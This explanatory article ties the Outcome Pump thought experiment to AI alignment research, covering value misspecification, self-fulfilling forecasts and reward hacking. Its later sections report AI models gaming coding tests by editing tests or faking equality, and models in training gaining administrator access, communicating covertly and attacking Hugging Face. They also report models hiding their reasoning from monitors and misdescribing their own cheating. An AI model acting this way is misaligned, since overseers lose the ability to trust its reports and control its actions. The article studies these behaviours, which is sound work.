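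It is less clear what the ordinary chances are. They can't be the user's own expectations, since the user never thought of the gas main. Some readers took them to come from quantum physics, but then very little may be left to chance in the few minutes after the user presses Enter. If no firefighter is close enough to arrive in time, every history that meets the target requires a freak event, and nobody has good intuitions about which one is most probable. Yudkowsky also allows that, with a strong enough Pump, aliens might happen to be passing, but another reader objected that they would have had to set out long beforehand.

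The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that no wish is safe, at least for modest wishes. It helps less in an emergency. The user in the story uses the Pump because ordinary help isn't coming, so the ordinary ways of fulfilling the wish are already unlikely.

### What the wish shows about AI

Yudkowsky didn't want the novel read as a lesson about AI. In the 2010 thread, he removed a mention of Friendly AI, his name for safe and beneficial AI, from the opening post and said he felt strongly about keeping the subject out of the story. By contrast, readers have long treated the Outcome Pump as a model of an AI with a badly chosen objective.

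One of them, the LessWrong user quinesie, proposed an Outcome Pump 2.0 that resets time unless someone presses an "Accept Outcome" button. The corresponding AI would predict the results of a plan, show them to a person and wait for approval. quinesie thought that at worst it would keep making useless proposals until someone switched it off. Others replied that such a Pump selects for a pressed button, and a falling brick could press it just as a satisfied user could. An AI might also turn everyone into happy idiots who press it constantly. The new button fixes the problem of the beam, since a dead user can't press it, but the design still uses the user's approval as a proxy for a good outcome.

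In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as most people, and would do so when asked. If the hard part was supposed to be producing a usable function that ranks outcomes as humans would, he argued, it had turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. He did not claim they had said that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

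In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay, complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he had once said exactly that. Without naming anyone, he points out that the example contains no AI and says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of their shortest full description. He considers this relevant to what people would have to make a superintelligence want, not to what it could predict or understand.

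The note responds to a cruder claim than Barnett's. Barnett argued that people can now access a long description of human values by asking a model, without writing it out. In the story, that would be real progress. A user could connect a language model to the Pump and specify an outcome that the model rates as good, which would rule out both the explosion and the broken neck.

Two difficulties remain. Suppose the model wrongly approves one bad outcome in a thousand. If good outcomes ordinarily happen 10% of the time, this hardly matters. If they happen once in a billion times, mistaken approvals outnumber correct ones by about a million to one, so the Pump would mostly find the model's errors. The other difficulty is the one Yudkowsky stresses. The Pump acts on whatever target its user connects, but an AI that can recognize a good outcome need not be trying to bring it about. Barnett's evidence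 bears on whether people can specify what they want, and much less on whether training makes a powerful system pursue it. LessWrong readers had not settled the matter by January 2025, when one of them posted the question *Is "hidden complexity of wishes problem" solved?*

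## Unintended solutions and self-fulfilling forecasts in AI

Two problems in AI research resemble Harry's experiment. A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that comes true partly because someone announced it. In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers describe accurate forecasts as fixed points, but none of the work below mentions the novel. The comparisons with Harry and the Outcome Pump are this article's own, as are the worked figures for the bank with three depositors.

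### A bank that fails because of a forecast

Suppose a bank has three large depositors and fails if at least two withdraw their money. A forecaster announces that the bank will fail with probability p. Each depositor reads this and independently withdraws with probability p. The true chance of failure is then f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

A forecast p is accurate only if f(p) = p, which holds only at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the forecaster announces 0, nobody withdraws and the bank survives, and if the forecaster announces 1, everyone withdraws and the bank fails. Announcing 40% would be wrong, because it makes the true chance of failure about 35%.

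A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the announced probability of failure and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. An accurate forecast of p has an error of (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so its expected error is p(1 − p). This is 1/4 at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the bank's survival to its failure.

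Harry's loop has the same structure, since the warning was as consistent an outcome as the factors would have been. But a forecaster can publish a number that turns out to be wrong, whereas Harry could only have found a paper that matched the one he would later send back.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not an accurate one. In its example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once announced. Announcing 10% or 90% gives an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain raises its true chance to 94.6% and gives an expected error of only 0.054, the lowest possible. A forecaster trying to get the best score would therefore exaggerate the danger and very likely cause a run.

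Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one, but the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest accurate probability. For questions with three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be this close to an accurate one.

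### From Predict-O-Matic to performative prediction

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts to a debate that began in the 1920s about whether anyone can publicly predict social events. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on what the forecaster announces. The proof doesn't guarantee that there is only one such forecast.

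Abram Demski turned the problem into a story about AI, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019, according to LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*). A company builds a machine to predict whatever its customers ask about, and the characters argue over whether a machine built only to predict well could steer events. Some readers doubted that this would happen by default, because training on past data doesn't reward a system for changing the future.

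Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a model could still come to manipulate outcomes through its forecasts. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Competition between models might favour those that manipulate. A model might carry habits from historical data into situations where it has influence. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* adds that the machine need not model itself in detail, because believing that extremely good predictors exist could be enough.

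*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats the subject mathematically in a general form. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it predicts. A model is performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data that result when people act on its predictions. For the bank with three depositors, the stable forecasts are again 0, 1/2 and 1.

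Suppose a forecaster covers many such banks, announces one probability of failure for all of them, and keeps replacing it with the failure rate that follows. Starting from 40%, the forecasts fall to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%, and then towards zero. Starting from 60%, they climb towards 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues think a system that learns like this could be safer than one that maximizes its score, because the procedure doesn't select for a particular fixed point. Whether the banks survive still depends on the starting forecast.

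*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learning method whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight converges to performative stability. Ordinary learning methods can therefore arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without anyone aiming for one.

Data collected afterwards will not reveal the problem. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it gives rise to never contradict it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one available. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues that the same problem arises in medicine. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, the deaths make the model look accurate.

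### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding a forecast only when nobody reads it. After the system answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer. An automatic process waits for the event and scores the hidden answer against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

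They tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. If a company would earn 6 with no published forecast, the correct hidden forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The only published forecast that would come true is 10.5.

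Armstrong and O'Rourke's method removes the incentive to manipulate, but the forecast still affects the outcome. If the bank would fail 5% of the time without a forecast, announcing 5% would lower the chance to about 0.7%. This can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want forecasts that prevent what they predict.

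The method also needs questions that a machine can settle while the answer stays hidden. To learn whether a treatment works, doctors would have to try it in the hidden cases too. Nobody may put the same question to a second system after the first answer disappears, because the first system might then forecast a world in which people read the second answer. Heitzig's more basic objection is that anyone reading the forecast knows that the assumption behind it is false, so it describes the wrong world.

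Another approach is to make the forecast conditional on how people respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. The wave arrives unless distancing prevents it, so any single probability the forecaster announces is wrong. But the forecaster can correctly predict a wave without distancing and no wave with it.

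Only one of the two predictions is ever tested. In Hudson's example, patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The best-scoring pair of forecasts is 90% without the care and something above 90% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and nobody finds out that the second number was false. Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete, so that each gains only by being more accurate than the others. A forecaster then no longer benefits from making the outcome more predictable, because that improves its rivals' scores too.

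None of this determines which forecast to publish when several would be accurate. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the consequences of a forecast out of the predictor's training and leave the choice to separate code with explicit, audited criteria. If the code chose the forecast with the least predicted harm, it would announce a forecast of 0 for the bank. Harry's experiment had no such human-written selection rule.

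Heitzig prefers to give the system no choice to make. It would report a range of probabilities. In simple cases, one end of the range is the chance of the event with no forecast, and the other is the accurate forecast that repeated announcements would lead to from that starting point. If the bank had a 40% chance of failing with no forecast, the range would be 0% to 40%. If the chance were 60%, it would be 60% to 100%. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every accurate forecast, but for this bank the range would be 0% to 100%, which would give the depositors no information.

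### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Reward hacking resembles the burning building case more than Harry's loop. In that case, the Outcome Pump met the stated condition but horrified its user. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured reward hacking in AI systems that write code by altering tests from two standard benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers instructed the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so a model could pass only by cheating.

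On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the required answer, or code that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer based on the count. Some redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

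These tasks have no honest solution, so the rates do not measure how often a model would cheat when it could succeed honestly. The benchmark resembles the case where Anthony multiplies wrongly, which also has no honest solution, rather than the case in the novel.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported less success with changing the prompt in June 2025. Reward hacking rates were 80% with the original prompt, 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended (figures reproduced in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

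Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, or 20% when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time, or 37.5% when told not to.

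The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models cheated less.

### Closing one route leaves others

In both reward hacking and Harry's experiment, a stated condition allowed solutions that its author had not imagined. Ruling out one solution often leaves others, as Yudkowsky found when he tried to patch the wish about the burning building. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them, but could still write code that recognized the tests. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks.

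Rogero describes a more serious case at OpenAI. For over two months, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July 2026, revoked the access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

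### Why training is not a time loop

Training is a search in which a model tries something, receives a score, and changes slightly in whatever direction raises it. A cheat that works once therefore becomes more likely next time. Rogero cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training went on.

Unlike training, Harry's loop does not score answers by how close they are. A paper reading 397 × 459 is nearly right, but it is exactly as inconsistent as one reading 101 × 101. Even if history repeats until it is consistent, no record remains of which passes came closer. A trained model is therefore likely to find exploits it can stumble on or reach by small improvements, whereas a loop could contain a message that no gradual process would lead to. Similarly, retraining the bank forecaster would almost never end at 1/2, because any small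 deviation grows with each round, but a time loop could settle there.

The difference also affects which remedies work. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by reporting that it needed human attention. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A similar option would hardly have helped Harry, because resolving to copy any paper that read "no answer" would only have added one more consistent message to the others.

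Developers can also watch thousands of attempts, change the tests and train again, whereas Harry saw one paper and gave up. But AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86% to 89% on the altered LiveCodeBench problems. Rogero warns that using such monitors as part of the training signal can teach models to hide their reasoning while still cheating. Developers can't rely on asking the models either. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.
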